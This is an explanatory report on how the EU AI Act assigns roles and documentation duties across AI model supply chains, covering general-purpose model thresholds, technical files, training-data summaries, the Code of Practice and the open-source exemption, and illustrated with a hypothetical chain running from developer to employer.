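# Regulation of AI model supply chains: who is responsible and what must be documented

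## How a model passes through several hands and what EU law calls each party

An AI model supply chain is the series of people and organisations who train an AI model, alter it, pass it on, build products with it and use those products. Sometimes one company does all of this, but often a developer publishes a trained model online, strangers modify it, and a business unknown to the developer sells a product built on the modified model. Regulators have to decide which of these parties must assess the risks, keep the documentation and take responsibility for any harm.

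The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), assigns duties by role. A party may be a "provider", a "deployer" or one of a few other things, and its role determines what it has to do and document. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and EU lawmakers first amended it in July 2026, through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). As the Austrian regulator RTR points out, lawmakers modelled these roles in many respects on EU product law, the rules for goods such as medical devices. Such roles suit goods that a manufacturer makes, an importer brings into the EU and a shop sells, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who downloads it can change and republish the same day.

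### From training to use

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a developer adjusts these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. This first training run usually costs far more than anything done to the model later.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specialised body of text, which changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. Compression makes the file smaller, usually through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Quantisation loses some accuracy, and testing is needed to find out which behaviours it has changed. Merging combines the weights of two or more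 versions of a model, for instance by averaging them. The merged model therefore has more than one source model, and may have needed no new training.

Somebody then has to host the file, either on a public site for download or on a cloud service that runs the model and sells access to it. A software company integrates the model into a product by adding an interface, instructions and connections to other data, and a customer uses the product. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) describes such stages as the natural points where one organisation hands over to another, and warns that the stages and their order vary between systems.

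An invented chain of five parties shows how this can go:

- Developer A trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and uploads it to a public hosting site.
- Firm B fine-tunes A's model on 1 billion tokens and uploads its own version.
- Volunteer C compresses B's version and uploads the smaller file.
- Company D downloads C's file, builds a tool that ranks CVs and sells it under its own brand.
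- Employer E buys the tool and uses it to decide which applicants to interview.

A, B and D are businesses, and everyone operates in the EU or offers their work there. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and a common rule of thumb estimates it at six per parameter per token. A's run therefore took about 7.2 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). B's took about 4.8 × 10^19, or one fifteen-thousandth as much, and C's compression took hardly any. These ratios are a poor guide to who influenced E's shortlist, because a billion tokens of well-chosen text can change how a model judges a CV.

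### Models, systems and roles

The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. D's tool is an AI system, and the model is the trained component inside it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's 68 original definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model but not an "AI model" alone. A general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different downstream systems. The Act's documentation duties for models apply to general-purpose models. For a narrow model, the main question is what system somebody builds around it.

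The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for distinguishing general-purpose models from narrow ones. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training A's model took about seven times that much compute. The test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. At 10^25 FLOP, about fourteen times the compute used for A's model, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" and its provider has heavier duties. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

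A provider is whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for sale or for free. A contractor who builds a model for a client is therefore not its provider if the client releases it. Placing on the market means making something available in the EU for the first time, and making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission considers a model placed on the market when it is first uploaded to a public repository or first offered over a programming interface or cloud service. It also counts a model used only internally if the model is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights.

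A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An importer is a party in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of a party outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available on the EU market. The AI Act defines importers and distributors only for systems, not for models. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left both definitions unchanged.

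On these definitions, three parties in the chain get a clear first label and the rest do not.

| Party | First label | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Firm |
| Hosting site | None that clearly fits | Uncertain |
| B, fine-tuner | Downstream modifier, probably not a provider | Uncertain |
| C, volunteer | None that clearly fits | Uncertain |
| D, toolmaker | Provider of a high-risk system | Firm |
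| E, employer | Deployer | Firm while E uses the tool as sold |

A's case is close to one of the European Commission's examples, in which a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository and the developer, not the repository's owner, is the provider. A's location makes no difference. If A had released the model only outside the EU and clearly excluded its use inside, the Commission would regard D as the model's provider once D put a product containing it on the EU market, and D would then be responsible for a training run it had no part in.

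B is harder to classify. The guidelines use the term "downstream modifier", but Article 3 does not define it. The Commission regards a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification used a third of the original training compute, and B used far less. B is not a distributor either, because its file is not a system. B's status is uncertain because it depends on whether B has published a new model or a variant of A's. Only a new model would be placed on the market for the first time by B. A year after the Commission published its guidance, Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, still regarded the threshold for fine-tuners as in urgent need of further guidance.

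C probably has no label under EU law, because compression involves almost no training, a bare model is not a system, and a volunteer may not be engaged in a commercial activity. If C were a consultancy that published compressed models to attract clients, only the first two reasons would apply. The hosting site usually does act commercially, but it too may fall outside the definition of "distributor" as long as it stores only models.

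D's status is clearer. One of Teichmann's examples of a system provider is a firm that builds a general model into software for screening job applicants, and the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. D is also a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a system provider that integrates a model, whether its own or another party's. For another party's model, the definition refers to "contractual relations", which fits poorly with a free download from a stranger, but D is the provider of its tool either way. If D were an American company and a Dutch firm brought the tool into the EU under D's name, the Dutch firm would be the importer, and any later reseller would be a distributor.

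E is only a deployer unless it does something that makes it a provider under Article 25, such as putting its own name on the tool. The job applicants have no duties, but the Act applies to them as "affected persons".

One party can hold several roles. If A also sold a chatbot running on its own model, A would be the provider of both the model and the chatbot. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that obligations can apply at both levels.

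### Why each party sees only its neighbours

Suppose the tool E uses ranks applicants with foreign names too low. The cause might be A's training text, B's fine-tuning data, C's rounding of the weights, the instructions D wrote for the model, or a combination of two of these that are each harmless alone. E sees only the rankings. D can test its tool, but it has no access to A's data and may never have been in contact with C, and A does not know that D exists.

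The problem of many hands, as political theorists call it, arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can fairly answer for the whole of it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argued that the problem changes when the contributors are separate organisations, connected only by the data that flows between them. Each organisation then has an "accountability horizon", their term for the point in the chain past which it no longer knows who is involved or what they did. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts (the standing instructions that companies give a model before a user types anything), describes an example in which each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt and see only that one, although the model's behaviour depends on all of them.

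More openness between companies would not fully solve this problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between knowledge that a supplier withholds, probably for commercial reasons, and risks that no supplier knows about, either because the one who created the risk never noticed it or because it arises only when the components are combined. Disclosure rules can address withheld knowledge, but D or E has to test the finished product to find the unknown risks.

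Who should be responsible is open to argument. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell concluded from Cobbe and her colleagues' paper that often no single entity can legitimately answer for an algorithmic result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a milder approach, dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That seems fairer to D, but it would leave a rejected applicant to find out who C is. A law that names one party in advance therefore has some merit, provided that party can get the information it needs.

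Engler and Renda criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for its "linear view of the AI value chain", in which one company places a system on the market and another uses it. They described seven common arrangements, including one in which a second developer fine-tunes the first one's work and one in which a company combines several existing systems into a product. In several of the seven, it was unclear who would count as the provider of a high-risk system, and in several, neither party alone could examine and change the system well enough to meet a provider's duties. They expected contracts to fill many of the gaps.

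Part of this criticism is now out of date, because the final Act gives A duties of its own, whereas the 2021 draft did not mention general-purpose models. The rest still holds fairly well. None of the seven arrangements has a volunteer in the middle, though Engler and Renda conceded that their list was probably incomplete, and contracts are of little help between parties who have never dealt with each other. Even in commercial chains, a company building on a cloud service may have a contract with the cloud company and none with the model's developer, as Schnurr (2026) observed in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. Schnurr wrote for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple. Such companies have an interest in light duties for suppliers, but the observation does not depend on that interest.

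It is hard to say how common chains like A to E are. The paper *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) describes the evidence about dependencies between organisations as still relatively underdeveloped.

### When the rules apply

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
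| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, set the last two dates, replacing the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to Recitals 2 and 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the dates changed because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. The law firm Cooley reports that industry and member states had raised serious concerns about the pace.

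The Omnibus did not move the dates for general-purpose models, so duties start at different times at the two ends of the chain. If A released its model after 2 August 2025, its duties began on release, while D, who has the most use for information about the model, has no high-risk duties before December 2027. D may have even longer. Under recital 39, if D lawfully sells even one copy of its tool before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes that design. The recital contains no test for whether replacing C's file with a newer model would count as a significant change.

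## What the developer of a general-purpose model must document

As the provider of a general-purpose model, developer A must write a technical file for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. D will need some of these documents, but they don't cover what B and C did to the model after A made it.

### Which models count as general-purpose

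Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the breadth of its abilities. The definition treats self-supervised training as typical but does not require it. In this kind of training, a model learns from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before any release on the market.

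The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give developers a two-part test for whether a model is general-purpose. The model must have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and be able to generate language (including code and speech), images or video. The Commission used compute because it concluded that it could not list every task a general-purpose model must be able to perform, and because compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. It emphasised language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It chose 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, which one of the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) describes as a sign of generality. The Commission raised the threshold from a lower figure in an earlier draft because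 the smaller models among its reference examples came from non-commercial researchers, and it considered them unrepresentative.

Whether a model is general-purpose depends on the range of tasks it can do as well as on its training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess is not general-purpose, since it generates neither language nor pictures and can do only one thing. The speech-transcription model mentioned earlier passes the two-part test because its output is text, but it is too narrow to be general-purpose. Under the guidelines, models that only read text aloud, sharpen images, simulate the weather or compose songs are not general-purpose either. A model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

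If A had trained its model on 2 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would have used about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold, and could have argued that it had no duties. That argument would be weak if the model could still translate, summarise, write code and answer questions reasonably well. A developer near the threshold must therefore judge how general its model is. The guidelines contain no benchmark for this, though the Commission may add some later.

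### The technical file and the information for downstream providers

The technical file is the most detailed of the four documents. Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to describe in it the model, its training and testing, and its evaluation results, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the text as it stood after the July 2026 amendments. The provider must give the file to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, on request, but does not have to publish it or submit it in advance. National authorities that need the file request it through the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines. Officials must keep any trade secrets in it confidential.

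Article 53(1)(b) matters more to D because it requires the provider to give information to companies that intend to integrate the model into their own AI systems. The Commission expects providers to do so without waiting for a request. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page explains that these companies need to understand the model well to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties.

Two annexes to the Act set out the minimum contents of the documentation. The table compares *Annex XI*, which covers the technical file, with the list on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, which covers information for downstream providers.

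| Information | Technical file (Annex XI) | Downstream information (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable kinds of AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policies | Yes | Yes |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions, infrastructure and tools for integration | Yes | Yes |
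| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated them | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and main characteristics of the data, and how the provider obtained and selected them | Yes | No |
| Checks for unsuitable data sources and methods of detecting bias | Yes | No |
| Training methods, and design choices with the reasons for them | Yes | No |
| What the model is designed to optimise for | Yes | No |
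| Training compute and training time | Yes | No |
| Known or estimated energy consumption | Yes | No |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware and software | No | Yes |
| Versions of relevant software | No | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | No | Yes |

The items that appear only in Annex XII are practical. For example, D's engineers need to know how long a CV the model can read. Most of the items that appear only in Annex XI concern how A made the model. For a recruitment tool, the most important of these is how A looked for bias in its training data. A must be ready to explain this to the AI Office, but the minimum list for D does not include it. D's list also does not include evaluation results, although Article 53(1)(a) requires them in the technical file.

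D might still be entitled to more than the Annex XII list. The information must also give D a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable D to comply with the Act. D's tool is a high-risk system, so D could reasonably argue that it needs to know how A tested for bias. A could reply that its methods are a trade secret and that the duty to inform downstream providers does not override the protection of confidential business information. The article has no rule for resolving such a dispute. D's argument seems strongest for test results, which reveal little about how A built the model.

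Annex XI allows a provider to adapt the technical file to the size and risk profile of its model, so A's can be shorter than one for a much larger model. Energy use may be the hardest item for A to state precisely. If A did not measure it, A may estimate it from the computing resources used. Suppose A trained on chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second on average and drew 700 watts. The run would have taken about 500,000 chip-hours and used 350 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. Another developer might include cooling or failed trial runs and report a much higher figure for the same model. The Commission can prescribe a common method of measuring compute and energy. In 2026 it consulted developers and others on how to measure energy use over an AI system's whole life, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports.

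### The copyright policy and the training summary

EU copyright law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting such reservations, using state-of-the-art technology. One policy can cover all of a provider's models. The article does not require the provider to publish the policy, so an author who wants to know how A handled reservations may have to rely on the training summary.

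That summary, required by Article 53(1)(d), is the only one of the four documents that the provider must make public. The provider must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published in July of that year. The template has three parts: general information about the provider, the model and the data; a list of data sources; and how the provider dealt with copyright reservations and illegal content. It covers every stage of training, from the first run to later fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model only retrieves while answering a question.

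How much a provider must disclose depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets:** the provider names the large ones.
- **Licensed and other private datasets:** brief information is enough, and the provider has to name a private dataset obtained from a third party without a commercial licence from rightsholders only if its use is already publicly known.
- **Web scraping:** the provider names its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), gives the period of collection, describes the content and lists the most heavily scraped domains.
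- **User data:** the provider discloses whether it trained on data from users of its products, and which products.
- **Synthetic data:** the provider names any general-purpose models on the market that generated training data for it.

The list must contain the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. For small and medium-sized companies, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on training summaries reduces this to the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If A scraped 2 million domains, it would have to list 200,000 of them as a large company but only 1,000 as a small one. A local newspaper could easily be missing from either list even if A had copied its whole website. The Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders' questions about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary.

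To protect trade secrets, the Commission requires a provider to report the size of its data only within three broad ranges for each type, such as text or images, and not how much each source contributed. The Commission hopes that downstream providers will use the summaries to assess how diverse the data are and to reduce discrimination. D could learn from A's summary which large datasets A used and some general characteristics of the data, but probably not whether A's text contained enough about people with foreign names for the model to judge their CVs fairly.

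A provider must publish the summary by the day it releases the model, on its own website and wherever it publicly distributes the model, including hosting sites. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish it. They may leave out information that is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve, but must state and justify each gap.

### How complete the published summaries are

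By January 2026, about five months after the duty began, very few developers seemed to have published a summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many large developers had released updated models since the template appeared. They then searched more widely and found four documents labelled as summaries and a fifth, for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, with a similar structure but a different title.

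They then graded all five using 242 checks, such as whether the provider gave a contact address. Each check earned full, half or no marks, and important checks counted for more. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score covers whether readers can find and understand it.

| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
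|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The high grades show that a developer can fill in the template well without being a large technology company. They are weaker evidence that the public now knows what went into these models, because the researchers graded the documents without comparing them with the training data. Bria AI scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. Microsoft left out whole sections and answered one question about data with a general assurance that it obeys privacy law. Its low grade does not show a breach, because it first released Phi-4 in December 2024 and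 so has until August 2027 to publish a summary.

The missing summaries are more troubling than the grades. The researchers may have missed some, because there is no standard place to look for them. Bria AI's, for example, was a Google Drive file linked from a compliance page. But the researchers checked the obvious places, and Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements. The Commission could not fine anyone for a missing summary until August 2026, and more developers may have published one since.

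### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can help providers with the other documents. It is a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the most capable models. All providers must still use the template for the training summary.

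The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) commits signatories to keeping their documentation up to date, providing relevant information to those entitled to it, and ensuring the quality, integrity and security of what they record. The main tool is the *Model Documentation Form*, which combines the contents of both annexes. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, so A could fill in one form and give D only the items marked for downstream providers. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of any request for items.

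The form also covers some things that neither annex mentions explicitly. Dastra's online copy of the *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the model's unique name, the public versions that the documentation covers, and evidence of the model's authenticity. As evidence, A could supply a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Anyone could then check whether a file was an exact copy of A's. The check would not help D, because C's compression changed the file and therefore its hash.

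The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, and an April 2026 copy of the Commission's list had 28 names. By September, one name had been added and eight removed, all of them little-known organisations such as Lawise and Cyber Institute. The Commission gave no reason on the page for the removals.

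A provider that does not sign the code of practice has the same legal duties. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" and explain why they are adequate, and the Commission then assesses them. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything the code covers. Signatories do not have to make this case, and the AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Signing does not prove that a provider complies with all of Article 53. Blankvoort and colleagues looked for training summaries from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI after all four had signed, and found none.

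The lenient period ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, took the requests to mean that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the thresholds, drafted their documents and appointed a representative. The firm sells this kind of help, so it has an interest in making the expectations sound demanding, but the Act already requires all three steps.

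### Updates, developers outside the EU and the most capable models

A must keep both the technical file and the downstream information current throughout the model's life, including after release. The European Commission considers that life to begin with the first large training run and to include everything A later does to the model. If A itself fine-tunes or compresses the model, the result would normally count as the same model, and A would update its existing documents. A has no duty to document the result when B or C makes such changes. A must also update the training summary if it trains the model on new data that change the summary's content. It can do this every six months, but must do it sooner if the change is significant.

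Updates may not help D much. D has a copy of C's file, which C made from B's version, which B made from the version A had published at the time. If A has since improved its model and rewritten the documents, D needs the documents for the old version. D can identify them only if B and C recorded which version they started from.

A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the technical file exists and that the developer has met its other duties, keeps a copy of the file for ten years after the release, and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and inform the AI Office. If A were a Canadian company, D could contact A's representative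 in the EU, but the representative's duties are to the authorities, and Article 54 does not oblige it to help D.

Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, which can be before training begins because developers plan their compute in advance. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce risks at EU level. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack and theft. Under Annex XI, its technical file must also describe the evaluations and their results, any adversarial testing and adaptations such as fine-tuning, and, where applicable, how the software components fit together. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but the Commission does not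 accept safeguards as grounds for removing a model from this category. A's model is far below the threshold, though the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### What A has to produce and what reaches D

Suppose A is an EU company that released its model in March 2026 and has no exemption. It would record its compute estimate and the method used to reach it, then fill in the documentation form, including the 8 billion parameters, the 15 trillion tokens, the reasons for its main design choices and its energy estimate. It would keep the full version ready for the AI Office. It would also adopt a copyright policy and publish its training summary on its own website and beside the model on the hosting site.

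The information for downstream providers is harder to deliver, because A does not know who they are. The simplest solution is for A to publish it on the model's page, where D can find it if C's page links to B's and B's links to A's. If A sent it only to named companies, B might not qualify, since Article 53(1)(b) applies to providers of AI systems and B publishes only a model. D does provide a system, but A might object that D is integrating C's file and not A's model. D would have a good answer, because the Commission's view is that minor modifications do not create a new model.

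The Annex XII list covers the kinds of data A used and how A curated them. Even if D receives everything on the list, it will not learn about the billion tokens B used to fine-tune the model or how much accuracy the model lost when C compressed it. A would have even fewer duties if its licence qualified as free and open-source, because Article 53(2) would then exempt it from providing the technical file and the information for D.

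## Which openly released models are excused

A developer that offers a model for free download on a public site qualifies for an exemption only if it also lets everyone use, change and pass on the model, makes no money from access to it, and publishes enough information for others to work with it.

### What the exemption covers

Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts the developer of a qualifying open model from preparing the technical file for regulators and the information for downstream providers. Article 54(6) also exempts a developer outside the EU from appointing an EU representative. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that these two duties remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

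A model with systemic risk is not exempt, even if its licence is open. If the European Commission designated A's model as having systemic risk after its release, A would have to write a technical file about a training run that might have ended long before. An exempt developer therefore has good reason to keep records. It needs at least an estimate of its training compute to show that it is below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects such estimates to be accurate to within 30% and developers to record their method and assumptions.

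An exempt developer must still cooperate with the authorities, because the exemption does not cover the paragraph containing that duty in the European Commission's text of Article 53. It may also need a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, because the open-source relief from that duty is for components "other than general-purpose AI models", according to the European Commission's *Recital 89* page.

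Some open models need no exemption because the Act does not apply to them. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A guide on the hosting site Hugging Face, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), takes this to cover work "primarily aimed at" releasing a model as a scientific artefact. That reading is generous, because "primarily" is weaker than "sole" and a university that allows commercial use of its model can expect companies to build products with it.

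### What the licence must allow

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer qualifies for the exemption only if the licence lets users obtain, use and modify the model, and redistribute it with or without changes. For safety reasons, the developer may check who its users are, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It may also require users to credit it and to apply the same or comparable terms if they redistribute the model.

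A licence may also let people who modify the model keep their versions closed. In *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, the law firm Slaughter and May reads the guidelines as accepting both kinds of licence. A could therefore require B to share its fine-tuned version openly or let B sell it as a closed product, and would qualify either way.

The guidelines give four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

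- The licence allows only research or other non-commercial use.
- It forbids redistribution of the model or its components.
- It restricts use above a certain number of users, for instance by requiring an additional licence.
- It requires a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

A licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Any such restriction must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly single out particular users. A ban on using the model to develop biological weapons would almost certainly be acceptable, but a ban on use by the developer's competitors would not, because it has nothing to do with safety.

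Suppose A's licence prohibited use in recruitment. A could point out that the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use because of its effects on people's rights. D could reply that the Act permits recruitment tools that meet its requirements, so a complete ban goes further than necessary. The guidelines do not settle the point, so A would be taking a risk by relying on the exemption.

### How the developer may make money

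Under Recital 103 of the Act, a component that its developer sells or "otherwise monetise[s]" should not benefit from the open-source exceptions (European Commission, *Recital 103*). Article 53(2) itself does not mention money, so a developer could argue in court that a recital cannot add this condition. The Commission nevertheless enforces it as part of the test, and its guidelines classify several common arrangements.

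| Arrangement | Does the Commission regard it as monetisation? |
|---|---|
| Free for academics, paid for businesses (dual licensing) | Yes |
| Free up to a certain scale of use, paid above it | Yes |
| Users must buy support, training and maintenance to get the model | Yes |
| Available only on the developer's own site, behind a paywall | Yes |
| Available only on the developer's own site, free but with paid advertising | Yes |
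| Free download with optional paid support | No |
| Free download with a paid premium version or paid add-ons | No |

The two rows about the developer's own site apply when the model is available only there. If A ran a paid service for its model but also offered the same weights for free download elsewhere, the paid service would look like an optional extra. Uploading a model to an open repository is not in itself monetisation.

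A developer can also lose its exemption by requiring personal data. The Commission treats a release like a paid one if people must hand over personal data to get the model, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from them. Many developers ask for a name and email address before a download. If A did this only to keep out known attackers, it could keep the exemption, but adding the addresses to a marketing list would end it.

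The Commission's guidelines are more lenient than the recital on technical support and stricter on personal data. The recital gives technical support as an example of monetisation without distinguishing optional from compulsory support. It accepts the collection of personal data to improve compatibility or interoperability, which the guidelines do not. A developer that sells optional support is probably safe while the Commission follows its guidelines, but the Court of Justice could read the recital more literally.

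Monetisation does not count in transactions between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in annual turnover or assets. Both parties must be that small, so this exception would not help a tiny developer selling to a large employer.

### What the developer must publish

To be exempt, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and how to use it. A model available only through a programming interface therefore does not qualify, even if access is free. The European Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating the model into a system, such as instructions and tools.

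This overlaps with the information that a developer without the exemption must give to downstream providers. A would publish part of that information for everyone instead of preparing a separate document for companies like D. A would not have to publish how it curated its training data or any test results. The guidelines also set no standard for how detailed the account of limitations must be. A statement like "The model may produce biased output" would be true of nearly every language model and of little use to D, which needs to know whether A's model treats foreign names differently.

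### Three licences under the test

Many developers release models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. It grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" right to copy, modify and distribute the work, which satisfies the Commission's licence test. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* describes Apache 2.0 as likely to qualify, along with the MIT licence and OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models. The guide gives OLMo 2 as its example of an exempt model.

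Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, fails because any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model "must request a license from Meta". Only a handful of companies are that large, but the guidelines list this kind of threshold among the disqualifying terms. The guide also classes the earlier Llama 3-8B, whose licence has the same threshold, as not exempt. D would never come near 700 million users, but it benefits from the clause because, without the exemption, Meta must give D the information that the developer of an Apache-licensed model can withhold.

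The licence for Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a harder case. It is the MIT licence with one added condition. According to the text reproduced by AboutCode, a project that catalogues software licences, a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue "shall prominently display 'Kimi K2' on the user interface". The condition depends on scale, which counts against it. But it requires only a form of credit, not payment or permission, and the Commission allows licences to require attribution. K2's licence therefore probably passes, though a regulator could object that a permanent label on a product's interface is closer to advertising than to an ordinary credit.

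Moonshot changed its terms for the next model in the series. It released the weights of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). *Kimi's tightrope*, a commentary from the same month, describes the new licence as a way to combine open weights with revenue from the companies that host the model. A licence that requires hosting companies to make a paid deal before offering a model fails the Commission's test, because it requires a commercial licence for a specific use. The licence may not matter for a model of K3's size. If training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot would have to rebut the presumption of systemic risk before it could claim any exemption.

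### Whether openness makes up for the missing documents

Lawmakers justified the exemption by reasoning that openly licensed models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information ensures a high level of transparency (*Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*). Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, welcomed the exemptions on behalf of Linux Foundation Europe, which promotes open-source software and so has an interest in them.

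In practice, D can run an open model on its own computers, test it on as many CVs as it likes and keep using the version it tested. A company that rents access to a closed model can test it too, but the supplier may replace the model later. Paperwork might also deter a developer from a release that earns it nothing, and without A's release, B and C would have had nothing to work on.

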